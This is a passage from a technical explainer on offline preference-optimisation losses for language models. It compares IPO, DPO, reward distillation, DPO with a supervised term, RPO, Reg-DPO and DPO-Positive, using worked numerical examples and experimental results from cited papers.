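| 90% | 2.20/β | 0.40/β |
| 99% | 4.60/β | 0.49/β |
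| 100% | infinite | 0.50/β |

IPO is therefore the tighter of the two at any given β, which matters when comparing them in experiments.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In the largest, judges had no preference among 1,000 responses, and the dataset contained 1,000 random comparisons, so the correct result was to leave the uniform reference model unchanged. DPO concentrated probability on a few responses that had happened to win, and at small β it reduced the probability of some losing responses to about e^(−57). Raising β hardly helped DPO, whereas IPO with a large β stayed close to uniform.

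*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target may be too small to correct the reference model. With β = 0.1 the target is 5. If the reference model's log-probability for y_w is 6 below that for y_l, a model with zero IPO loss still gives y_l 2.7 times the probability of y_w. This is the pessimistic pair described in the previous section. A smaller β can correct it by raising the target, but this also loosens the restraint on every other pair.

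In the opposite case, the reference model already matches the judges on a prompt, so the ideal margin is zero, but IPO still targets a nonzero margin. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a class of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under fairly mild assumptions, if minimising such a loss improves the model on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must also move the model away from the optimum on prompts where the reference model was ideal.

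### The squared penalty inside DPO

DPO contains a penalty much like IPO's, at least early in training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts the common offline losses into one family, f(u), where u is β times the margin and f is a convex function with a negative slope at zero.

| Loss | f(u) | Effect on the margin once u passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−u)) | Pushes it up, ever more weakly |
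| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | None |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | None |
| IPO | (u − 1)² | Pushes it back down |

(Tang and colleagues scale IPO so that its target is 1/β instead of 1/(2β), which only changes the meaning of β.)

While the model is close to the reference model, margins are small, and a Taylor expansion around zero gives

average loss ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β · (mean margin) + ½ f″(0) β² · (mean squared margin)

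The middle term is the preference term, and it rewards larger margins because f′(0) is negative. The last term penalises margins of either sign and pulls the model back towards the reference model.

For DPO, f(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)). Its first derivative is −1/(1 + e^u), which is −1/2 at zero. Its second derivative is e^u/(1 + e^u)², which is 1/4 at zero. So

DPO loss ≈ 0.693 − (β/2) · (mean margin) + (β²/8) · (mean squared margin)

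If the quadratic approximation were the whole loss, the best margin for every pair would be 2/β, and DPO would be IPO with a different β. But the next term in the expansion, −β⁴/192 times the fourth power of the margin, counteracts the quadratic penalty, so DPO starts with a restraint like IPO's and loses it as the margin grows. At u = 1 the approximation gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. At u = 4 the approximation is back at 0.693, its value before training, while the true loss has dropped to 0.018.

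This is the hidden penalty that Nguyen and colleagues try to correct by reweighting. The penalty averages over the stored pairs, so it is not a KL penalty even where the approximation holds. In the three-response example, P1 and P2 both have a squared margin of 1.45 on the stored pair. But on pairs that each policy would generate itself, the mean squared margin is 0.43 for P1 and 1.58 for P2, because those pairs include C.

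Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training T5 models of up to 700 million parameters to summarise text. With a large β, the two rose and fell together, with the KL divergence ranging from roughly 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from roughly 0.03 to 3. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and became a poor guide to the KL divergence. The penalty therefore works best while the model is still close to the reference model, when regularisation is least needed.

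They also compared the losses on quality, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the peaks had similar heights at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared losses and about 10 for the others. A second comparison, with PaLM 2 as the judge, also found little difference in quality between the losses.

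The evidence that IPO resists overoptimisation better than DPO may partly reflect tighter restraint at the same β. In the Pythia experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the largest IPO model showed little or no decline, but the study used the same seven values of β for every method. The models studied are all small and date from 2024 or earlier, though the arithmetic that explains why the methods need different β values doesn't depend on model size.

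### Targets from a reward model

IPO gives a narrow win and a crushing one the same target. Fisch and colleagues instead set the target pair by pair, in a method they call reward distillation. They first train an ordinary reward model on the judgements and use it to score both responses in each pair, once, before the main training begins. The language model then minimises

L = (r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) − β · margin)²

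With β = 1, if the reward model scores B 1.2 above A, the target margin is 1.2, the same as the margin of P1. If it scores B only 0.1 above A, the target is 0.1. Because the scores are finite, the margins are too. If every winner gets a reward of 1 and every loser gets 0, the loss reduces to IPO, up to the scale of β.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective. Their proof does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that rewards are finite, that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, and that the training pairs cover all possible pairs of responses. No real dataset comes close to meeting the last condition, but the pairs need no human labels, so developers can generate as many as they are able to score.

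That matters in the three-response example, where the margin between B and C is 0.51 under P1 and −2.15 under P2. Sampling C once and scoring it against B is enough for the loss to distinguish the two policies. Whether the loss is lower for the right policy depends on how well the reward model scores a response that no judge has seen.

To guard against a bad reward model, Fisch and colleagues use several and look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference model. In practice, they train the policy towards whichever reward model it currently fits best and add γ KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the reversed divergence from the previous section. This divergence is 0.12 for P1 and 0.93 for P2. It is higher for P2 because A and B, which the reference model often produces, have lost most of their probability.

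The experiments used PaLM-2-XS and Reddit summaries, with training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set, so length was often a misleading cue. On biased data, distillation clearly beat both DPO and IPO, especially with the added KL term. On unbiased data, the methods performed about equally.

Iterative versions of DPO, which collect new pairs as training proceeds, usually outperform the offline version. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) found through controlled experiments that a key reason is the separate, explicit preference model that labels the new pairs. The resulting method, DP3O, trains such a model and distils its knowledge into the policy offline. Zhang proves a tighter generalisation bound for DP3O than for DPO with hard labels, because soft targets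 have less variance. Soft labels, such as "77% likely to be better" rather than "better", also give even DPO's logistic loss a finite best margin, which removes the problem this section began with.

### Consistency guarantees

Limiting the margin might have a price, if a restrained model learns the judges' ranking less well. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study when a low preference loss guarantees a good ranking. Their yardstick is the ranking error, the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. They call a loss consistent for a class of models if

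excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss), with Γ(0) = 0

for every model in the class and every distribution of data. "Excess" means relative to the best model in the class, with a correction for what the class can't represent. When such a bound holds, bringing the loss to its minimum also brings the ranking error to its minimum.

The first theorem is a negative result. If two responses are so similar that no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart, a model that scores them equally, with the tie broken the wrong way, has a ranking error of 100%. Its logistic loss is 0.693, only 0.005 above the lowest that any model in the class can reach. As the responses become more similar, this gap shrinks towards zero while the error stays at 100%, so Γ can never be below 1 and the bound is vacuous. The argument covers DPO's logistic loss, SLiC's hinge loss and any other continuous loss that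 never increases with the margin.

Mohri and Zhong say that modern language models naturally fit the assumptions. That seems doubtful, because a network that can scale up its outputs freely can separate any pair it can rank. They treat this case in another theorem. For a finite set of pairs with noise-free labels, driving the DPO loss to zero brings the ranking error to zero by sending the margins to infinity, which is the growth that Azar and colleagues set out to prevent.

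Their remedy is to require a minimum gap γ, replacing f(u) with f(u − γ). A wrongly ranked pair has u ≤ 0 and so costs at least f(−γ), which leads to

excess ranking error ≤ (excess shifted loss) / f(−γ) + A_γ

With the logistic loss and γ = 1, a wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 1.31, so an average shifted loss of 0.13 means that at most 10% of pairs are in the wrong order. The last term, A_γ, measures how far the class falls short of the required gap. It is about 0.99 for the nearly identical pair above, so the shift doesn't help in the case that motivated it. The guarantee is useful only for pairs that the model can separate by a reasonable amount.

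If scores can differ by at most K and K is less than γ, A_γ cannot fall below a minimum, which is lower for steeper losses. With K = 1 and γ = 2, the minimum is 0.67 for the hinge loss, 0.44 for its square and 0.30 for its cube. Mohri and Zhong interpret IPO as a squared loss with the gap built in. They state the theorem for losses that never increase, but the central step also works for IPO. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least the square of the target, which is 25 when β = 0.1, so if the average loss is 2.5, at most 10% of pairs can have such a margin. However, a positive margin only means that y_w has become more likely relative to y_l than it was under the reference model, so y_l may still be the more likely response.

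In a test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements with γ = 1, final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss. Limiting the margin evidently didn't stop IPO from learning the ranking. The test didn't measure drift from the reference model or the quality of generated text.

Mohri and Zhong's own method, SA-DPO, makes the required gap proportional to how much the two responses differ in meaning. On the most ambiguous fifth of UltraFeedback pairs, Llama-3-8B ranked 70% correctly after SA-DPO and 59% after DPO. In comparisons scored by an automatic judge, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with SA-DPO beat its DPO counterpart 58.5% of the time. SA-DPO looks promising as a way to improve rankings, but it keeps the logistic loss, so its margins still have no upper limit. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, where the method should require only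 a small gap, the margin reached about 6.3, compared with 1.7 for DPO.

### Equal margins, different policies

P1 and P2 both have a margin of 1.204. If β is 0.415, this is IPO's target, and both have an IPO loss of zero. The same holds for any policy in which B is 2.5 times as likely as A, even if C has 99% of the probability. Changing the shape of the loss can't help, because any function of the margin alone gives all these policies the same value.

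Azar and colleagues describe the same situation in an appendix. With three responses and data on only two, their loss has infinitely many minimisers. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data cover every response the reference model can produce. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to training under constraints and adds guarantees for finite samples, but the loss on a single pair still doesn't depend on C. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) noted that IPO controls the ratio between two responses without keeping either one's probability near its starting value.

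A finite target may still reduce likelihood displacement indirectly, because the gradient vanishes once the margin reaches the target, and the pair then stops changing the probabilities of other responses. But if the preferred response has lost probability by then, nothing in the loss restores it. Restoring it requires a term that depends on the value of a single log-ratio, not only on the difference between two.

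## A supervised loss on the preferred response

The simplest such term is the loss that developers already use in supervised training, applied to the preferred response. Adding it to DPO with a weight λ gives

L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

The reference model is frozen, so lowering this supervised term is the same as raising the preferred response's log-ratio. In the three-response example, −log π_θ(B) is 1.204 under the reference model, 0.693 under P1 and 2.303 under P2. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.332 for P1 and 0.493 for P2. The two policies have the same loss under DPO and IPO, but any positive λ gives P1 the lower loss.

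### How the term changes each update

Write g for DPO's gradient weight, β σ(−β × margin). With the supervised term, a training step on one pair moves the parameters along

(g + λ) ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − g ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)

DPO's two pushes share the weight g, which shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, g falls from 0.05 to 0.0007 by the time the margin reaches 50. If λ is 0.01, the supervised push is then about 15 times as strong as DPO's.

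Yan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their gradient analysis. Where DPO's gradient on the preferred response fades to zero, the gradient with the supervised term approaches −λ/π_θ(y_w|x), so training can still raise the preferred response's probability after the rejected one has all but vanished. (Their printed loss has the wrong sign in front of the supervised term, but the gradients are right.)

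The supervised term also changes the direction of the update, whereas for a single pair β only scales the step along the difference between the two responses' gradients. Over a batch, β has slightly more influence because it affects how much each pair counts, but it never favours raising the preferred response's probability over lowering the rejected one's. With the supervised term, the update gradually shifts from contrasting the two responses towards imitating the preferred one as g shrinks.

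This does not guarantee that the preferred response gains probability from the start. Write ∇_w and ∇_l for the two gradients. A small step on one pair raises log π_θ(y_w|x) only if

λ > g · (⟨∇_w, ∇_l⟩ / ‖∇_w‖² − 1)

The right-hand side is positive when the two responses are so similar that lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. The CHES score detects this situation. If the ratio in the bracket is 1.5 and β is 0.1, λ must exceed 0.025 at the start, but only 0.006 once the margin reaches 20. With a λ between these values, the preferred response would lose probability early in training and regain some of it later, although updates from other pairs complicate this.

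The supervised term also affects responses outside the pair, because probabilities sum to one. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO's gradient would leave C's score unchanged, while the supervised term would push it down with a strength of λ times C's current probability. This push is therefore almost three times as strong at P2, where C has 86% of the probability, as at P1.

Flex-DPO, a related variant from Yan and colleagues, works inside the logistic loss by giving the preferred response's log-ratio a coefficient β⁺ and the rejected one's a smaller coefficient β⁻. With β⁺ = 1 and β⁻ = 0.5, the loss is 0.354 for P1 and 0.667 for P2, so Flex-DPO also separates them. But its pushes on the preferred and rejected responses still fade together. Flex-DPO beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on mathematics problems. On a poetry task with β⁺ fixed at 0.1, lowering β⁻ stopped helping below about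 0.08, which Yan and colleagues attribute to training becoming too similar to ordinary supervised learning.

### Imitation compared with a KL penalty

The supervised term prevents P2 but does not keep the model close to the reference model. On the single pair in the example, DPO plus the supervised term is lowest when B has all the probability, whatever λ is. That policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.204, compared with 0.704 for P2. An explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 would have stopped the model close to P1. In practice, a small λ and a single pass through the data stop the model long before B has all the probability, so it stays near the reference model partly because training ends early.

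If the supervised loss averages over the reference model's own responses instead of the preferred ones, it equals KL(π_ref‖π_θ) plus a constant. This is the reversed divergence that Fisch and colleagues add to reward distillation. With β and λ both equal to 1, the minimum in the example has probabilities of 0.19 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.30 for C, which is very nearly P1. C keeps exactly its original probability for any positive λ. Papers often use "DPO+SFT", where SFT is short for supervised fine-tuning, for both this version and the one that averages over preferred responses.

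The supervised term also treats the preferred response as worth copying, although the judge said only that it was better than the other one, and both may be poor. DPO uses only the comparison. If an unseen response is better than both, as in Song and colleagues' example of three responses along a line, the supervised term hinders a change that would improve the model.

### Planning for the worst reward function

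The supervised term began as a practical fix, but *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives it from pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst where the data leave the reward uncertain. The paper calls the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

They set this up as a game between a policy π and an opponent who chooses the reward function r. The policy solves

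max over π, min over r: η · [average r of π's responses − average r of baseline responses − β KL(π‖π_ref)] + L_data(r)

L_data(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of r on the recorded judgements. The opponent chooses r to make π look bad, but L_data penalises any reward function that contradicts the judges. The weight η sets how much making π look bad counts relative to that penalty.

In the example, the opponent can give C a very low reward without contradicting any judgement, because none involves C. A policy that moves probability onto C therefore scores badly in this game, regardless of C's actual quality. Lowering B's reward below A's would contradict the only judgement in the file.

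The baseline is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Without it, the opponent could lower the rewards of all responses by the same amount, which would reduce the policy's score without changing the fit to the data. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments.

Nobody can solve this game directly for a language model, since it would require finding the worst reward function for every candidate policy. The way out is to swap the order, so that the opponent chooses r first and the policy then responds to a known reward. That inner problem is ordinary RLHF, whose best policy is π_r and whose best value is β log Z(x). For a baseline response y_0, the expression becomes

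η · [β log Z(x) − r(x, y_0)] + L_data(r)

Substituting DPO's formula for r(x, y_0) cancels the partition function, as in the derivation of DPO, and leaves

−ηβ log π_r(y_0|x) + L_data(r) + a constant

The same substitution turns L_data into the DPO loss. The penalty for relying on unsupported rewards becomes a term that trains the policy to imitate the baseline. If the baseline consists of preferred responses, the full objective is DPO plus the supervised term, with λ = ηβ.

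The swap is the step that needs the most care. In the original game, the policy must do well against every reward function the opponent might choose afterwards. In the swapped game, it must do well only against the one already chosen, which is generally easier. The two games have the same value when the set of available reward functions is compact and "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any mixture of two reward functions in the set, some third member gives the opponent at least as good a result against every policy. A set that contains the average of any two of its members is convex-like. Linear reward models form such a set, but neural networks of a fixed architecture generally do not, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size computes exactly.

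### What the guarantee requires

For the original game, Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee. Let N be the number of preference pairs, and suppose that the true reward function is in the set and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then, with high probability, the learned policy's average reward falls short of any chosen policy π by at most

[√6 (1 + e^R)² (κ² + 1) ι + 4 KL(π‖π_ref)] / (4√N)

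Here ι measures the complexity of the set of reward functions and grows with the level of confidence required. The coverage coefficient κ of the chosen policy π is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the set, of the function's error on the reward difference between π's responses and the baseline's to its root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. If all the ratios are negative, κ is zero.

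In the example, a policy that always answers C has an infinite κ, because two reward functions can give A and B the same rewards but give C completely different ones. A policy that always answers B has a κ of zero if the baseline also always answers B, because both policies then get the same reward under every reward function. The theorem's guarantee is therefore strongest when the chosen policy resembles the baseline, and there is no guarantee for policies that the data do not cover.

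The bound shrinks with 1/√N, the usual statistical rate, but the factor (1 + e^R)² can be enormous. It is 14 when R is 1, 22,000 when R is 5 and nearly 500 million when R is 10. Even if κ and ι are generously set to 1 and the KL term is ignored, bringing the shortfall down to a tenth of the reward range takes about 29,000 pairs when R is 1 and about three billion when R is 5. The theorem therefore offers little numerical reassurance for realistic datasets unless rewards span a narrow range. The factor reflects a real difficulty with comparisons, because when one response is far better than another, nearly every judge picks it, and the labels then carry little information about how much better it is.

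The settings in the theorem also differ from normal practice. It sets β to 1/√N and makes η shrink at the same rate, so the weight λ = ηβ falls in proportion to 1/N, whereas developers usually choose λ by trial and error. The theorem's bound on rewards limits how far the policy can move. In the example with R = β = 1, the loss is lowest when B has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, which gives probabilities of 0.26 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.20 for C. Standard training code has no such bound, so minimising the loss puts all the probability on B.

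Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to the swapped game, and so to the loss people train with, but only for sets of reward functions that meet the convexity condition. A further corollary covers prompts from a new distribution, provided no prompt is much more common there than in training.

### A counterexample without convexity

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the convexity condition is essential. They construct a problem in which DPO plus a supervised term, averaged over the reference model's responses, can miss a good, well-covered policy no matter how heavily that term is weighted.

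The construction has two equally common prompts and four possible responses, which we call Safe, X, Y and Poor. The only two candidate reward functions, the true one and a rival, differ only in whether X or Y is the best answer to the second prompt. The reference model gives X and Y a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of pairs in the data. The table shows the second prompt for n = 1,000 and β = 0.072.

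| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rival reward | Best policy for rival reward | Best policy for averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| X | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Y | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| Poor | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

X and Y are so rare that the dataset may contain neither. The chance of this is at least 6%, and about 13.5% when n is 1,000. If neither appears, both reward functions fit the data equally well. The supervised term doesn't separate them either, because the two corresponding policies are identical except that X and Y are swapped, and the reference model gives X and Y equal probability. Using the preferred responses in the data for this term wouldn't help, since Safe has the same probability under both policies, and so does Poor.

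If the learner picks the rival, it gives Y half the probability on the second prompt, although Y is worthless. Its average reward there is 0.25, while a policy that always answers Safe would get 0.5. That policy is at most twice as likely as the reference model to give any response, so the data cover it very well. A method with a single-policy guarantee should match it closely.

A smaller β makes the failure worse, because it magnifies the rival's mistaken preference for Y. With β = 0.05, Y gets about 96% of the probability. A larger β avoids this, but then the first prompt causes trouble. There Safe has a small positive reward and the other responses have none, and a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference model to take full advantage. Huang and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the shortfall, each of which holds with a probability of at least 6% and for every non-negative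 weight on the supervised term:

| Value of β | Shortfall is at least |
|---|---|
| At most 1/(2 log n) | 1/16 |
| At least 1/(2 log n) | log 2 / (16 log n) |

The second bound shrinks very slowly, from 0.0063 for a thousand pairs to 0.0031 for a million, whereas a shortfall proportional to 1/√n would have dropped by a factor of 32. The setting β = 1/√n from Liu and colleagues' theorem falls under the first bound once there are about 75 pairs, so it gives no protection here.

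The last column of the table shows what would happen if the candidate set were convex and so included the average of the two reward functions. The average gives X, Y and Safe the same reward of 0.5, so the policy gains nothing by favouring a rare response and puts nearly all its probability on Safe. The average fits the data as well as either candidate, and the supervised term would favour it. Because the actual set excludes the average, the learner has to risk favouring X or Y. The original game avoids this risk even with only two candidates, because a policy that relies on Y does badly if the opponent then chooses the true reward function.

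It is harder to judge how much this matters for real models. The proof uses only two policies, whereas a large network can represent many, perhaps including some close to the average. The proof also breaks ties against the learner, and breaking them at random would halve the chance of failure. Because it constructs a new problem for each dataset size n, with X and Y becoming rarer as n grows, it doesn't show that more data never helps on any single problem. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for DPO plus a supervised term, but it doesn't show that the combination usually fails. Huang and colleagues' own method, which replaces the KL divergence with a chi-squared one, achieves the usual 1/√n rate on the same problem.

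They find the result surprising because of a parallel in online learning, where the model can get judgements on new responses. There, subtracting the supervised term encourages exploration and gives strong guarantees without any convexity condition.

### Results on language models

In the first tests, the term had a clear effect on probabilities and a smaller one on quality. Liu and colleagues followed the published training recipes for two Zephyr chat models, one based on Mistral-7B and the other on Gemma-7B, and added only the supervised term, with η = 0.005. In both models, the preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability than under DPO.

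GPT-4 compared the answers on prompts held out from the training datasets and favoured RPO over DPO 56% of the time for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, so its standard error is about four percentage points and neither result is far from chance. RPO also scored higher on public benchmarks, by varying amounts. The table also includes a later test on Llama-3-8B by Yuan and colleagues, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are corrected for length.

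| Test | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-7B, MT-Bench score | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.3% | 26.1% |

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a much larger benefit on mathematics in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled worked solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired those that reached the right answer with those that didn't, and trained on the pairs with DPO plus a supervised loss averaged over tokens. Accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1% after one round, compared with 61.8% for DPO without the supervised loss. Further rounds raised it to 81.6%. The supervised loss may have helped so much because the preferred solutions had reached the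 correct answer and so were usually worth imitating, whereas a preferred chat response may only be the better of two mediocre ones.

The Llama-3-8B result comes from a more careful search in February 2026. Yuan and colleagues started from a model with supervised training, used the UltraFeedback dataset, and tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With the best weight, 0.03, the length-corrected score rose by 1.8 points but the uncorrected win rate stayed at 21.9%, so the gain probably reflects shorter answers more than answers the judge rated higher. The share of evaluation pairs in which the model gave the preferred response the higher probability rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. They chose the weight by its AlpacaEval score, which slightly inflates the result.

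Weights from different papers are not directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the weighted supervised term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too small as a sum over a whole response, which suggests that their code averages over tokens. If so, with a weight of 0.03 and a 300-token response, the supervised term's gradient with respect to the response's log-probability has a magnitude of only 0.0001, while DPO's starts at 0.005 when β is 0.01. A term this weak can hardly change the early updates, which fits the small effect they measured.

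### Real videos as preferred examples

DPO is harder to keep stable in video generation, and the supervised term has helped more there. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) trains Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video model, on pairs in which a real video is always preferred to a generated one, so no human has to judge them. In an earlier trial, annotators took ten days to label 9,788 pairs of generated videos, and only about 11% of the pairs had a video that was both clearly better than the other and good in itself.

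DPO works less well on pairs of this kind. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it raised Baichuan2-13B's share of full-mark answers from 32.2% to only 32.9% when the preferred response was the dataset's own solution, compared with 37.1% when both responses came from a model of the same family.

A video model of this type learns to turn noise into a clean video, and does not readily give a probability for a finished one. Its squared prediction error serves as a substitute, with a smaller error standing for a higher probability. Let s be the change in error on the preferred video since the start of training, minus the change on the rejected video. The Reg-DPO loss is

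L = −log σ(−β s) + r · (squared error on the preferred video)

With r = 0, the same failure occurred as in language models. The errors on preferred and rejected videos both rose sharply while the loss fell, and the generated videos eventually degraded into a grid-like blur.

Du and colleagues tried five fixed values of r, from 25 to 500, and four proportional to DPO's gradient weight, from a fifth of it to twice it. The values are large because β is about 250 in this setting. A larger r made training more stable, but the benefit levelled off once r roughly equalled the gradient weight. At that level and above, the model's error on preferred videos was lower than the reference model's.

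By default, r is therefore set equal to the gradient weight. The upward push on the preferred response is then always twice as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, the same balance as in Flex-DPO with β⁺ twice β⁻. In principle, this gives up the constant push that motivated the supervised term, because that term now shrinks with the gradient weight. In the run, the weight fell only from about 125 to 90, so this hardly mattered.

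Human evaluators compared the resulting videos on two test sets, one of human activities and one of mixed content. The counts below are for visual quality.

| Reg-DPO compared with | Test set | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Human activities | 262 | 104 | 129 |
| Supervised training alone | Human activities | 258 | 95 | 142 |
| DPO | Mixed content | 169 | 232 | 99 |
| Supervised training alone | Mixed content | 203 | 173 | 124 |

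Reg-DPO's advantage over supervised training alone indicates that the rejected videos still contribute to learning. Supervised training alone made the videos more static. On the mixed set, it lowered an automatic measure of motion from 0.68 to 0.59, while Reg-DPO lowered it only to 0.67. Other automatic scores changed little, and image quality on the mixed set was slightly lower than before training. The preferred examples were all real videos, which are good targets for imitation, so the results may not carry over to pairs in which the preferred video is only the better of two generated ones.

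## Penalties that apply only when the preferred response loses probability

The supervised term keeps pushing the preferred response up however likely it has already become. In their 2024 paper on the Smaug language models, Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty called DPO-Positive, which acts only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model. The size of that fall, in log units, is

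h = max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x))

This is a hinge, a function that stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. DPO-Positive subtracts it from the margin:

L = −log σ(β · [margin − λh])

In the three-response example, B is more likely under P1 than under the reference model, so h is 0 and the loss is still 0.262. Under P2, B's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, so h is log 3, or 1.099. With β = 1 and λ = 5, the bracket drops from 1.204 to −4.289 and the loss rises to 4.303.

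(The usual abbreviation, DPOP, is ambiguous. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalises the answer that the reference model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.)

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Pal and colleagues were concerned with pairs whose two responses are nearly identical. These are common in mathematics, where a correct solution and a faulty one may differ in a single number. For example, the preferred response might contain "she has 42 apples left" and the rejected one "she has 48 apples left", with everything else the same.

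The words before the number are the same in both responses and follow the same text, so their log-probabilities cancel in the margin. At the number itself, DPO correctly raises the probability of "42" and lowers that of "48". The problem is with the next word, "apples", whose probability DPO raises after "42" and lowers after "48". The model's hidden embeddings for these two contexts are almost the same, so each change also affects the probability of "apples" in the other context.

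The downward push can easily be the stronger one. Suppose the model gives "apples" a probability of 95% after "42" and 80% after "48", with the remainder on one other word. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches one, so it is smaller after "42" than after "48". Suppose also that training adjusts only the unembeddings, and that the two hidden embeddings have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. Per unit of step size, the upward push then raises the log-probability of "apples" after "42" by 0.005 and the downward push lowers it by 0.018, a net change of −0.013.

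If the model already gives "42" a probability of 95% and "48" a probability of 4%, the same calculation for the number gives a gain of 0.09. Ignoring interactions between positions, about seven later words like "apples" cancel that gain, so in a long solution the preferred response as a whole becomes less likely.

The gradient weight on pairs like this also stays near its starting value for longer, because their two log-probabilities move together and the margin grows slowly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise argues that DPO may make strong updates on near-identical pairs, and suggests weakening the updates on pairs whose labels are uncertain.

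Once h is positive, a DPO-Positive step moves the parameters along

g · [(1 + λ) ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)], where g = β σ(−β · [margin − λh])

With λ = 5, the upward push is six times as strong as before, so the net effect on "apples" after "42" becomes 6 × 0.005 − 0.018 = +0.012.

In early 2024, Pal and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. That score also depends on the rest of the training recipe and a strong starting model, so it doesn't show how much the hinge contributed. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compared the losses more directly by training Qwen-0.5B for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, while DPO-Positive raised the probability of the preferred ones, lowered that of the rejected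 ones, and kept the model close to the reference model. A supervised term with a weight of 1 pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 1 and moved the model much further from the reference. On benchmarks, DPO-Positive scored within two points of DPO.

### Inside or outside the sigmoid

Because the hinge is inside the sigmoid, lowering the rejected response's probability can offset the penalty. If A's probability in P2 falls from 0.04 to 0.00016, the loss with λ = 5 returns to 0.262, the same as for P1, even though B's probability is still only 0.1.

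DPO-Positive therefore sets a relative limit. If the loss on a pair ends no higher than it began, the margin must be at least λh, so the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by at most 1/(1 + λ) as much as the rejected one's. With λ = 5, the limit is one sixth. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, where the rejected responses fell by 26.35, this would still have allowed the preferred ones to fall by 4.4.

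Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, it also fades with the rest of the loss. Adding the hinge outside the sigmoid, as L_DPO + λ′h, avoids this. With β = 0.1, λ = 5 and λ′ = 0.25, both versions start with an extra push of 0.25 on the preferred response. When the margin reaches 100 and h is 5, the extra push is about 0.0003 for the inside version and still 0.25 for the outside version. The inside penalty is therefore weakest on pairs that DPO has already separated, even if the preferred response has lost a lot of probability.

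Neither placement controls which responses gain the probability that the rejected response loses. If A falls to 0.12, B stays at 0.3 and C rises to 0.58, the hinge is zero and the loss is again 0.262. Cho and colleagues saw something similar in a toy problem with four prompts and four responses to each. DPO-Positive stopped the preferred responses from losing probability, but for one prompt the preferred response ended with almost the same probability it had at the start, and some responses outside the data gained probability.

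### Allowing a limited fall

If a small fall does no harm, a penalty that starts at zero may be too strict. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, therefore add a hinge outside the sigmoid that starts only after the preferred response has lost δ log units:

L = L_DPO + λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x) − δ)

They call this budget-controlled regularisation, and δ is the budget. They set λ to 1 and tried budgets from 1 to 8.

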